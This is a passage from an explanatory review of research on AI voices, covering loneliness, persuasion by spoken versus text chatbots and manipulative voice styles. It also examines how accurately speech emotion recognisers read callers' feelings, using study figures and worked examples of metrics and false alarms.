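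The same review describes experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness for a while, more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard. These results are compatible with the disappointing longer ones, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a month. A murmured "mhmm" is also meant to make people feel heard, so if an expressive voice does help, it may well be in this short-lived way.

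Most loneliness research that uses voice involves older people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of a smart speaker were less lonely two months later. Participants chose how often to use it, a weakness shared by the ChatGPT trial's finding that linked heavy use to greater loneliness. The review also covers a 12-week study of 50 older adults with chronic pain. Both groups talked to a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell significantly in the group with the fuller set of routines. This suggests the fuller routines helped, but because both groups used a voice assistant, the study can't show what the voice contributed.

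Pooling the trials hasn't yet shown whether conversational agents reduce loneliness in older adults. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials of loneliness with 190 participants in total. Its best estimate was a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, which would be a substantial benefit, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a very large benefit to serious harm. The review also covered robots, not just conversational software. Newer work on voice alone is at an early stage. *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025) tested whether an AI could hold telephone conversations with people in care settings, and 28 of the 33 residents approached agreed to take part. This is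 an encouraging sign that older people are willing to try it, but a study of that size can't establish an effect on loneliness.

### Attachment after the novelty fades

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week experiment that adjusted a language model's internal values to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to behave like someone who wants a bond with the user. People found the relationship-seeking versions less appealing as the weeks passed, yet grew more attached to them. If any extra trust in humanlike machines comes from novelty, as Heyselaar suggests, one might have expected attachment to fade as the novelty wore off.

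The main measure of attachment was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI increased this sadness. They also made people feel better understood, more comfortable sharing personal information and, by their own account, more reliant on the AI. Emotional conversations strengthened attachment further. The researchers point out that this isn't necessarily unhealthy, because human relationships also lose their early excitement as they deepen.

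The experiment varied the model's behaviour and not its voice, so it doesn't show whether a warm tone would have the same effect. But its results are a reason not to judge a companion by how much people enjoy it. A company could see satisfaction scores fall and conclude that users were losing interest when they were actually finding it harder to say goodbye. Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions of the model and weaker with the most extreme ones, perhaps because people found those cloying. If voices work the same way, people may miss a fairly restrained voice the most.

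## Whether a voice persuades better than text

People can enjoy a voice, or even miss it, without changing their minds. Researchers studying persuasion by a talking AI have to ask whether it persuades people at all, whether it persuades them more than the same words in text, and whether the style of the voice matters. An experiment may answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Suppose 300 people rate their support for a new tram line from 0 to 100. A hundred then hear an AI argue for the tram, a hundred read the same arguments in a chat window, and the rest talk to the AI about cooking. When everyone rates the tram again, average support has risen by 8 points among the listeners, 7 among the readers and 1 in the cooking group. The persuasion effect is therefore 7 points for speech and 6 for text, so speech added 1 point over text.

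Detecting a 7-point effect of spoken arguments takes far fewer people than detecting a 1-point advantage of speech over text. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 100 is about plus or minus 5.5 points. The spoken arguments almost certainly worked, since their effect probably lies between 1.5 and 12.5 points, but the extra effect of speech could be anywhere from −4.5 to +6.5 points. The researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point advantage.

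### Spoken AI against human speakers

OpenAI tested persuasion by voice as part of its safety work on GPT-4o in 2024. More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid affecting a close one. They either listened to a recording of the model or a person, or had a live conversation with one. OpenAI measured how much their party preferences shifted in a hypothetical choice.

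The model's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. The model seems to have come closer to a human when it didn't have to respond to anyone, which would fit the turn-taking problems of ChatGPT's voice mode at the time. These percentages don't show that its clips persuaded better than its conversations, because each has its own human baseline. For example, if people moved opinion by 4 points in clips and 10 in conversations, the model would have moved it by about 3 points in clips and 6.5 in conversations.

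A week later, the AI's persuasive effect had almost disappeared. OpenAI reports a remaining effect of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, which is close to zero whether these are percentage points or shares of the human effect. OpenAI played participants clips supporting the other side only after they had finished the follow-up survey, so those clips can't explain the fading. OpenAI gives no matching figures for the human speakers, so their influence may have faded just as quickly.

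OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice a low risk for persuasion and its text a marginally medium one. These ratings don't show that text persuades better, because the two were tested against different human baselines. The text test compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. The model's output was no more persuasive overall, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. The voice test compared the model with human speakers and measured party preference, which is probably harder to shift than an opinion on a single issue.

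The result may also be out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI is more persuasive in text than even elite debaters, so a current voice model might do much better than 65%.

Some newer evidence on speech comes from a very small experiment. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate their agreement with a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid". OpenAI's GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side over four turns. In the audio version, 24 people could speak to the AI and hear its replies. Nine people in a control group rated a statement of the same kind but chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The audio group moved significantly further in the AI's direction than the control group (p = 0.002).

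The control group had only nine people, so one or two unusual participants could change the estimate considerably. Moore and colleagues recruited some of their groups at different times, so the groups may have differed from the start. The system was the older chain of three programs. Participants also saw a transcript, so they could read the arguments. The experiment is evidence that an AI's arguments can still persuade people when a synthetic voice delivers them, but it doesn't show that the voice made the arguments more persuasive.

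Moore and colleagues also tracked people's opinions after each message in a larger set of conversations. About half the people barely changed their opinions, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then moved partway back. Those who shifted tended to receive more emotional messages, so emotional language may help persuade some people. But the AI may have become more emotional with people who were already changing their minds, and a separate analysis of 32 text conversations found no clear link between emotional language and persuasion.

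### The same message in speech and in text

The most direct comparison of speech and text comes from advertising research. *Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, compared a text assistant with a voice assistant that presented content about a brand. This preregistered comparison also appeared in *Internet Research*.

A voice assistant might persuade better than text for two reasons. First, a voice might make the assistant seem more human, so that its recommendations feel less like advertising. Second, listening might take more mental effort (cognitive load) than reading, because people can't skim or reread speech. People working hard to follow a message have less attention left to notice that it's a sales pitch.

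The voice assistant had no advantage over the text assistant. People liked the brand equally well after using either one, were equally likely to consider buying it, and recognised the attempt to sell them something to the same extent. They remembered the branded content better after using the text assistant, and they found the text assistant more human.

Ischen suggests that a voice can make it more obvious that the speaker is a machine. Readers have to imagine how typed words would sound, and may well imagine a person speaking, whereas a synthetic voice with odd stresses keeps reminding listeners that they are hearing a machine. This agrees with experiments by Schroeder and Epley, in which an actor's voice made a script seem more human only when the delivery had natural changes of pace and intonation.

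A modern expressive voice might therefore seem more human than text and be more persuasive. In Ischen's comparison, people who found the assistant more human tended to like the brand more and to be more interested in buying it. But the study didn't randomly assign how human the assistant seemed to each person, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything higher. The text assistant seemed more human than the voice assistant, yet it was no more persuasive overall. Either the benefit of seeming human was too small to detect, or something else about text cancelled it out.

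The memory result may matter more to an advertiser than how human the assistant seems. A customer who can't recall the brand a week later is unlikely to look for it in a shop. The memory result also fits the argument that persuasion depends on the amount of information, since listeners seem to remember less of what they hear.

In other experiments in the thesis, chatbots, including versions with extra humanlike features, were mostly no better than interactive websites at getting people to follow a recommendation. That makes it less surprising that adding a voice changed so little.

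Ischen's assistants predate the current speech-to-speech models, and neither OpenAI nor Moore and colleagues ran a matched comparison of speech and text. Such a comparison could give both groups the same words, in which case listeners would spend longer with the message, or the same amount of time, in which case readers could take in more arguments. Speech could be more persuasive than text when the words are matched but less persuasive when the time is matched, and a company choosing between a chat window and a phone line would probably care more about the result for matched time.

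### When trust and persuasion come apart

Many studies of voice measure trust but not persuasion, leaving readers to infer that one leads to the other. Ischen's thesis gives some support for that inference, because people who trusted a chatbot more also liked the brand more and were more willing to buy it. But two recent experiments, both with text chatbots, show that changing a chatbot's style can affect trust and persuasion differently.

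In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned a chatbot that argued against the experts, and afterwards they answered both questions again.

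The chatbot used the same arguments with everyone but presented them in four ways. One version was plain. A warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. Another related its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and the last version did both.

The plain version of the chatbot was the most persuasive, meaning it lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth reduced that drop by about 7 points, and adding only personal references reduced it by almost the same amount. The version with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, but this difference was not significant. Neither addition detectably changed how much people trusted the chatbot, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect on persuasion.

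Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between the versions. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Some people might have changed their answers without talking to a chatbot, and the experiment had no control group to check this, but such a lopsided result suggests that the chatbot had a large influence. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI trusted the chatbot's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

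Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise and personal references may have made people suspect an attempt to persuade them, and that the emojis may have made the chatbot seem less competent. They didn't test either explanation. The pharmacy line's "Hmm, good question" is the same kind of praise, so it might make some callers suspicious. But a warm tone of voice is less conspicuous than an emoji and may not arouse the same suspicion.

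*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found signs that trust and donations can move in opposite directions. Each of 360 people spent three minutes typing to one of eight chatbots that were raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbots covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

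Donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbots. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot trusted it 0.22 points less, rated its competence 0.37 points lower and felt worse themselves, yet gave slightly more (p = 0.05). Across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. By those figures, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person.

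The increase in donations was small and may have been due to chance, and the money was virtual. The absence of the expected loss is more informative. A chatbot that dwells on dying animals may be unpleasant to talk to and still make people feel they ought to help. Generosity may also have led to trust in general, rather than the reverse, because participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to give, and someone who had just given away €8 had a reason to think well of the chatbot that asked for it.

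Listeners could likewise rate a sad or anxious voice poorly and give anyway. Neither experiment tested this, since both used only text, but their results are a reason to be cautious about the many voice studies that collect trust ratings without measuring behavior.

### Male and female callers

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, Busby and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in live phone conversations, in which AI agents tried to change the views of 4,300 people in the United States on a political topic. Every agent had the same prompt but a randomly assigned voice that sounded either male or female.

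Earlier research found gender gaps in political persuasion but couldn't explain them. Men and women sound different but also tend to argue differently, and a study of human speakers can't easily separate the two. An AI can use the same strategy in a male or female voice. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the voice's gender made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the AI was.

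Despite this average, female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, which might include calling for a larger army. Male voices showed no such drop. A drop like this can easily be too small to detect in an overall average. If female voices lost 3 points on a quarter of the topics and nothing on the rest, the overall gap would be 0.75 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.2 points that 4,300 people would give if opinions varied as much as in the tram example.

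Agents given the same prompt may still say different things in a live conversation. Random assignment means that a reliable difference between the groups must have started with the voice, but the sound may not have caused it directly. For example, if people interrupted the female voices more often, those agents would have made fewer arguments.

The researchers describe the voices as differing in pitch, tone and speed, so the experiment shows that a large, obvious change in prosody can leave average persuasion about the same. It is weaker evidence about expressiveness because both voices were lifelike. Nobody heard a flat voice, so the callers' warmth or liveliness may have helped in both groups. The experiment also had no text group, so it can't show whether talking worked better than typing.

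### Voices that resemble the listener

A voice might also be more persuasive if it sounds like the listener's own. University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) describes work by marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. Hyun first analysed more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs seek investment, and measured how similar each speaker sounded to the investors who backed the project. She then studied more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Among those with audio, campaigns raised more when the speaker's voice was closer to the average voice of the target audience.

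These results could have other causes. People with a similar timbre are often the same sex and close in age, and an investor may prefer entrepreneurs who resemble him in ways unrelated to sound. Hyun also ran four experiments in which people listened to advertisements, and they trusted voices similar to their own more. Experiments deal with this problem better, but more trust doesn't guarantee more sales, as the two text studies show.

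The article presents the findings as a warning about AI voice cloning, in which software copies a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. But it describes only measurements of how similar voices were, and doesn't mention any test in which people heard clones of their own voices. A very close copy might work less well than a moderately similar voice, since many people dislike hearing recordings of themselves. Cloning scams also work differently. A criminal who imitates someone's daughter is lying about who is calling, whereas a sales agent with a familiar timbre might gain some influence without lying about its identity.

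If similarity does persuade, companies could exploit it easily. Hyun's software needs less than ten seconds of audio to analyse a voice, and almost any caller provides that much. A company might not need to clone the caller's voice, because Google's Gemini 4 Live comes with more than 2,000 voices and a system could pick the closest match.

### Authoritative, friendly and urgent voices

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects of voice style, but from one of the smallest experiments. It studied voices as "dark patterns", a term for designs that trick people into choices that benefit the company. The researchers made female synthetic voices in Mandarin sound authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant, at different strengths. In the main experiment, 36 people used the voices to shop or get answers to questions,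 and the system was designed to steer them towards a particular product or a false answer.

An authoritative voice raised the share of people's choices that went to the target from 22.7% to 77.3% for questions and from 2.9% to 61.7% for shopping. The paper's abstract reports an effect of up to 2,027.6%, which is the shopping increase as a percentage of its low starting value. In percentage points, the two increases are much closer, at 54.6 for questions and 58.8 for shopping.

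Friendly and emotional voices often worked best at moderate strength, and a very urgent voice could provoke resistance. People preferred authoritative voices for answers and more emotional ones for shopping. Zhang and colleagues report that the voices often influenced people without their noticing.

The table compares these results with the others.

| Study | Modality | Participants | What varied | Result |
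|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recorded audio and live speech | Over 3,800 | AI or human speaker | AI had 78% of the human effect in clips and 65% in conversations |
| Moore and colleagues | Speech with a transcript | 24, plus 9 controls | Persuasive or unrelated conversation | AI persuaded more than the control conversation |
| Ischen | Text and speech | Consumers | Text or voice assistant | Equal interest in buying, better memory with text |
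| Busby and colleagues | Live phone calls | 4,300 | Male or female voice | No overall difference in persuasion |
| University of Cincinnati | Recorded speech | Listeners in four experiments | Similarity to the listener's voice | More trust in similar voices |
| Zhang and colleagues | Synthetic speech | 36 | Style and strength of the voice | Authoritative voice added 55 to 59 points to the target's share |
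| Yazan and colleagues | Text | 407 | Warmth and personal references | Plain version persuaded most, no detectable change in trust |
| Genç and colleagues | Text | 360 | Chatbot's personality | Pessimism lowered trust, donations rose slightly |

An authoritative tone seems very unlikely to add 55 points to support for a tax policy. People have often held their political opinions for years, while Zhang and colleagues' participants were choosing among options they probably had no views about. Participants may also have taken the tone as a hint about which option was right, if the system used it only for the target option. A system that spoke every option in the same authoritative voice might have much less effect.

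Thirty-six people are also too few to give a precise estimate, even if each made many choices. The experiment used only female voices and a single language. Pitch helps determine the meaning of words in that language, so the same styles might work differently in English.

The effect of an authoritative tone is still worth testing on a larger scale, partly because it conflicts with what Moore and colleagues found about wording. In their text conversations, messages that appealed to authority, for instance by citing a doctor, were associated with less persuasion, and they found the same in a separate set of 750 debates. Both findings are correlations, but people may resist an explicit appeal to authority and still respond to an authoritative tone, because a tone makes no claim that they could challenge. The woman asking the pharmacy line about ibuprofen would be especially susceptible to such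 a tone, since she has no opinion of her own to defend.

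## Whether emotion can be read from a voice

Persuasion research examines how a machine's voice affects a listener, but a system that adjusts to its user's tone also needs information from the user's voice. Suppose again that a caller tells the clinic's booking line, in a shaky voice, "No, Thursday's fine." It is easy to confuse three claims about this call: that five people who hear the recording would agree she sounds upset, that she is upset, and that a program could detect either of these things. The first can be true without the second. If her voice is shaky because she has just run for a bus, all five listeners may wrongly conclude that she is upset, and a program that copies their judgments perfectly will be wrong too.

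Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, draw a similar distinction for research on faces. They point out that a posed expression can only test how viewers interpret it, because there is no real feeling to compare it with. Acted speech has the same limit. If an actor reads "It's eleven o'clock" in a furious voice without feeling angry, the recording can only test whether listeners hear anger.

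### The case for shared vocal signals

*Vocal communication across cultures* argues that emotional signals must have some universal properties, even if culture shapes the rest, because an alarm call helps only if others understand it. The psychologist Klaus Scherer argues that a person's appraisal of an event changes their breathing and muscle tension, and that these changes alter the voice.

In 1996 Banse and Scherer measured 29 acoustic features in portrayals of 14 emotional states. According to *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024), different combinations of features predicted which emotion listeners would hear. The voice was high and bright in hot anger, quiet and thin in sadness, and low, quiet and slow in boredom. The profiles for happiness, disgust and cold anger were weaker or less clear. This matters for call centres, where customers probably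 often express cold anger, for example by asking for the supervisor's name in an even voice.

Listeners can also recognise posed emotions in languages they don't speak. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, two cultural groups picked the intended emotion about 60% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2010 experiment in which Disa Sauter and colleagues played sounds such as laughs and screams to English listeners and to Himba listeners in Namibia. Each listener had four trials per emotion, and an average above two correct, the score expected from guessing, counted as recognition. Each group recognised the other's sounds for basic emotions such as anger and fear.

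Alan Cowen, who later founded Hume AI, and the psychologist Dacher Keltner think the voice conveys many more emotions than the usual six. In their work on prosody, listeners in India and the United States judged 2,519 speech samples from 100 actors in five cultures. According to *The expression of awe*, both groups reliably identified 12 emotions, including awe. In similar research on nonverbal vocalisations, or "vocal bursts", 4,031 people in five countries imitated recorded sounds and judged their meaning. A neural network trained on the results distinguished 24 kinds of expression. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* tested 22 positive emotions in two cultures, and listeners recognised most of them better from brief nonverbal sounds than from speech prosody.

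All this is good evidence that listeners agree, though the usual method probably exaggerates how much. *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* acknowledges that a fixed list of answers lets people make informed guesses. A listener who can rule out two of five options and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among all five. Actors may also express fear in a more typical way than frightened people do.

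### The case for variation

The best-known challenge to the idea that emotions can be read from expressions concerns faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on adults in many cultures, on children, and on people born blind. They used two tests that apply equally well to voices. An expression is reliable if people usually show it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they rarely show it otherwise. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also smile, cry or go quiet when angry, and they scowl for other reasons, so a scowl isn't enough to show that someone is angry.

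A later meta-analysis suggests that the link between emotion and facial expression is weak. It combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants and found the predicted expression in only about 22% of emotional episodes, according to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. Defenders of basic emotions reply that people hide or soften their expressions, as when someone smiles at a boss they are angry with. That may explain the mismatch, but a detector that relies only on the smile will still misidentify the emotion.

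None of these figures can be applied to the voice, because speakers might control their voices less well than their faces and so reveal more through them. In *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023) tested directly whether the way speech conveys emotion varies between individuals and cultures. They gathered 24 collections of recordings, with more than 3,000 minutes of speech by 432 people around the world, in which the intended emotion was known. They reduced each recording to seven factors, such as loudness and voice quality, and built statistical models to predict which of six emotions, or a neutral state, the speaker had intended.

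A model that used the same link between sound and emotion for everyone classified 40.8% of the recordings correctly, averaged across the categories. Allowing the link to vary by culture raised this to 48.6%, and allowing it to vary by sex and individual speaker as well raised it to 69.8%. The researchers tested these models on the same recordings they used to build them, so some improvement was to be expected. In the largest model, the pattern shared by everyone supplied only 20–25% of the prediction, and differences between individuals mattered most for every emotion except surprise. In a separate test on new speakers, a model of this type scored only 22.7%, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

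The low score is partly due to the model's simplicity, since listeners in other experiments do much better with posed speech. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues note that most acoustic measures average over a whole phrase, so they don't capture the changes in pitch within it that listeners can hear. Still, they reviewed nearly three decades of research and found no agreed description of how any particular emotion sounds. Different studies have linked sadness to low, moderate and increased variation in pitch.

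The two camps disagree less than one would think from their slogans. Scherer's appraisal theory predicts variation in expression, because two people can appraise the same event differently, and Barrett and colleagues accept that expressions match emotions more often than chance would predict. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri consider their results compatible with all the main theories. The theories differ mostly in how they explain why expressions vary. Whichever theory is right, that variation makes it hard for a company to label the emotion in one stranger's voice.

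### What speakers say they feel

Testing the second claim, that a voice matches what the speaker feels, requires asking speakers how they feel. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,285 phone recordings from 934 people, mostly American students. Several times a day, participants rated how content, sad and energetic they felt, then recorded a short description of their situation, thoughts and feelings. The researchers trained models on some participants and tested them on others.

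When models used everything in the recordings, their predictions correlated with people's own ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for energy and 0.24 for sadness, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Most of this accuracy came from the words, as transcripts alone reached 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. Standard measures of prosody alone reached only 0.15 for contentment and 0.11 for energy, and gave no usable prediction for sadness. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.37 would pick the more contented of two speakers about 63% of the time. With a correlation of 0.15, it would be right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

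The study's design explains part of the gap between words and tone. The researchers had told participants to talk about their feelings, which favours the words, although hiding explicit emotion words such as "happy" lowered the scores only modestly. The recordings also came from many different phones in many different places, which can distort the sound. Very strong feelings were probably rare, as few people stop to record a diary entry during an argument. The results are therefore a fairly good guide to the ordinary moods a voice assistant would encounter, but of little use for judging a caller who is screaming.

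An earlier paper, *(Not) Hearing Happiness* (Weidman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), had even more discouraging results. It compared recordings from daily life with people's reports of how happy they were at the time, across three studies with a total sample of 20,197. Three kinds of machine learning found almost no sign of reported happiness in the sound. Human coders did no better, which suggests that poor software wasn't the only problem.

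Comparing a voice with the same person's usual voice may work better. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* found that each student's voice shifted with their daily mood, and that acoustic features did the most to distinguish positive from negative moods. But it found no reliable link between voice and arousal, which is how calm or activated a person feels. A booking line also can't make this comparison for a first-time caller, because it has no record of her usual voice.

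### How a recogniser learns

A speech emotion recogniser learns from labelled recordings. Training brings the probability it gives each emotion closer to the labels, so the result depends heavily on where the labels came from.

With acted speech, the label is the emotion the experimenter told the actor to express. In the Emotional Speech Database, for example, 20 speakers each read the same 350 sentences in five styles: neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised. A recogniser called emotion2vec+large identified the style correctly in 97.6% of a sample of these clips, according to *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026). A company could truthfully advertise that figure, but a call centre could learn almost nothing from it about how well the recogniser would identify callers' emotions.

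Natural speech has no script, so outside raters label the emotion. The standard collection, MSP-Podcast, contains short clips from podcasts. At least five people rate each clip, and they cannot ask the speakers how they felt. They choose an emotion category and score arousal, valence (negative to positive), and dominance (weak to strong) from 1 to 7.

Raters often disagree about which emotion they hear in a voice. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, report that 22% of the training clips either had no agreed emotion or fell outside the eight main categories. Researchers used to throw such clips away, but the disagreement can be useful. If three raters hear anger and two hear contempt, a developer can train the recogniser to output "anger 0.6, contempt 0.4". Chatzichristodoulou,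 Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *MEDUSA*, found that replacing such graded labels with a single emotion lowered their models' scores by about 8% on average.

### How researchers score it

Simple accuracy can mislead when some emotions are rare. Suppose 90 of 100 clips are neutral and 10 are angry. A program that always answers "neutral" is 90% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore use measures that give every emotion equal weight:

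- **Unweighted average recall** is the share of each emotion's clips that the recogniser finds, averaged over the emotions. The lazy program finds 100% of the neutral clips and none of the angry ones, so it scores 50%.
- **Macro-F1** also penalises false alarms. For each emotion, precision (P) is the share of the recogniser's uses of a label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real cases it finds. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the average over all the emotions. The lazy program scores about 0.95 for neutral and 0 for anger, which averages to 0.47.

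Attributes such as arousal are scores, not categories, so they need a different measure. The concordance correlation coefficient compares the recogniser's scores (x) with the raters' average scores (y):

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, σ the standard deviation and μ the mean of each set of scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC is lowered by a constant error. If a recogniser scores every clip exactly one point too high, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67.

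### Results on natural speech

The largest recent contest used podcast clips and attracted 93 teams (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*). The winner of the category task, the MEDUSA system by Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, combined 14 models. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.432 over eight emotions and an accuracy of 43.2%, against 12.5% for guessing.

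Lertpetchpun and colleagues won the attribute task with an average CCC of 0.608. Their system scored 0.683 on arousal, 0.642 on valence and 0.498 on dominance. In the previous contest, no team's average passed 0.533 (Goncalves, Salman and colleagues, *Odyssey 2024*, 2024). The two contests used different test clips, so better systems may not account for the whole increase.

Even these scores probably overstate how well the systems can read emotion from a voice. The organisers excluded clips without an agreed emotion from the test, but a real call centre also has callers whose emotions are ambiguous. They also included 400 clips of each emotion, whereas neutral clips outnumber disgusted ones by about 20 to 1 in the training data. Both winning systems also transcribed the speech and analysed the words, and Naini and colleagues found that combining audio with text generally worked best. The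 contest therefore measures how well software can judge emotion from words and tone together, which is easier than judging it from tone alone.

### Whether newer models hear tone

A speech-to-speech model receives the sound of the voice, but it may still rely mostly on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short recordings and multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion. Five of the tested models could take audio.

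When actors read neutral sentences in emotional voices, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time, the best result of the five models. The clinic caller's speech is similar, with neutral words and an emotional voice. When the words matched the emotion, the same model did about as well from a transcript (38.8%) as from the recording (37.6%), so the sound seems to have added nothing. Sarcastic speech was harder, and from audio alone every model scored below the 39% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. On wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.7% and the best models scored 22.7%.

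| Test (all recorded audio) | Kind of speech | System | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Speech Database | Acted, five styles | emotion2vec+large | 97.6% | 20% |
| Interspeech 2025 | Podcasts, eight emotions | MEDUSA | 43.2% | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Acted, neutral sentences | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Wordless sounds | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 12.5% |

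Chen and colleagues used acted recordings that included the Emotional Speech Database, on which a specialised recogniser is nearly perfect. The cues were therefore in the sound, but the general models failed to use them, or at least to identify them.

*AHELM* (2025), a broad comparison of audio models, had similar results with dialogue from a television series. GPT-4o scored up to 57% from a transcript, while its audio version scored 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47%. The order reversed in a sarcasm test, as one would expect, since tone helps most when the words are misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66%, and the best transcript-based score was 58%.

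These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live may do much better. But the weakness also appears outside chatbots. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) tested eight approaches to emotion recognition on recordings in which tone and words disagree. In one scenario, a soldier records a loving message to his parents in a terrified voice. Most of the systems did well on standard datasets but lost accuracy on these conflicts. Standard tests can miss the problem because a system can classify most of their clips using whichever cue is easier.

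### New languages, datasets and speakers

Recognisers usually do worse on speech unlike their training data. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri found that the link between sound and emotion was fairly consistent within each collection of recordings but differed widely between collections. A recogniser can therefore learn patterns specific to one collection, such as how its actors perform anger, and score well on other clips from the same source. For most emotions, culture was the second most important influence, after the individual speaker. A system trained on English podcasts may therefore work less well when sold in Kenya or Japan.

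A minority of speakers can dominate even a large collection of recordings. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the speakers in the collection they used supplied roughly 80% of the clips. When they gave their model information about who was speaking, it relied too much on the familiar voices and its scores fell. Training it to predict the speaker's gender as a side task helped slightly.

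Health and age affect the voice too. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues list Parkinson's disease, depression, schizophrenia and autism among the conditions that can change how people produce or perceive emotional prosody. Parkinson's often makes speech quiet and flat, which is close to Banse and Scherer's profile for sadness. A recogniser could label every call from such a person as sad, and an average score over thousands of speakers would hide the error. Neither of the winning Interspeech papers breaks down its results by accent, age or health, so a buyer couldn't use them to tell which customers' emotions the system would misread.

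### Fifty angry callers

Suppose a company takes 1,000 calls a day and 50 of the callers are angry. Its detector catches 80% of the angry callers and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It will flag 40 callers who are angry and 95 who aren't, so about 30% of the 135 people it flags are angry.

In a test with 500 angry callers and 500 others, the detector would flag 400 of the angry callers and 50 of the others, so 89% of its flags would be right. That share drops to 30% among real callers only because few of them are angry. A company therefore can't use results from a balanced test, like the one at Interspeech, to estimate how often an alarm will be right. Overall accuracy doesn't show this either, because the detector would classify about 895 of 1,000 real callers correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would get about 950 right.

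A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more angry callers. If it caught half the angry callers and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others, it would flag 44 people, more than half of them (25) angry. It would miss the other 25 angry callers.

Errors do more harm to groups that the detector misjudges more often. For example, the original detector might wrongly flag 20% of the customers who aren't angry in a group that habitually speaks loudly. With the same share of angry callers, only 17% of the flags in this group would be correct. If the company used the flags to keep a list of "difficult" customers, people in this group would appear on it more often than others, even if they were no more difficult.

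### Uses the evidence can support

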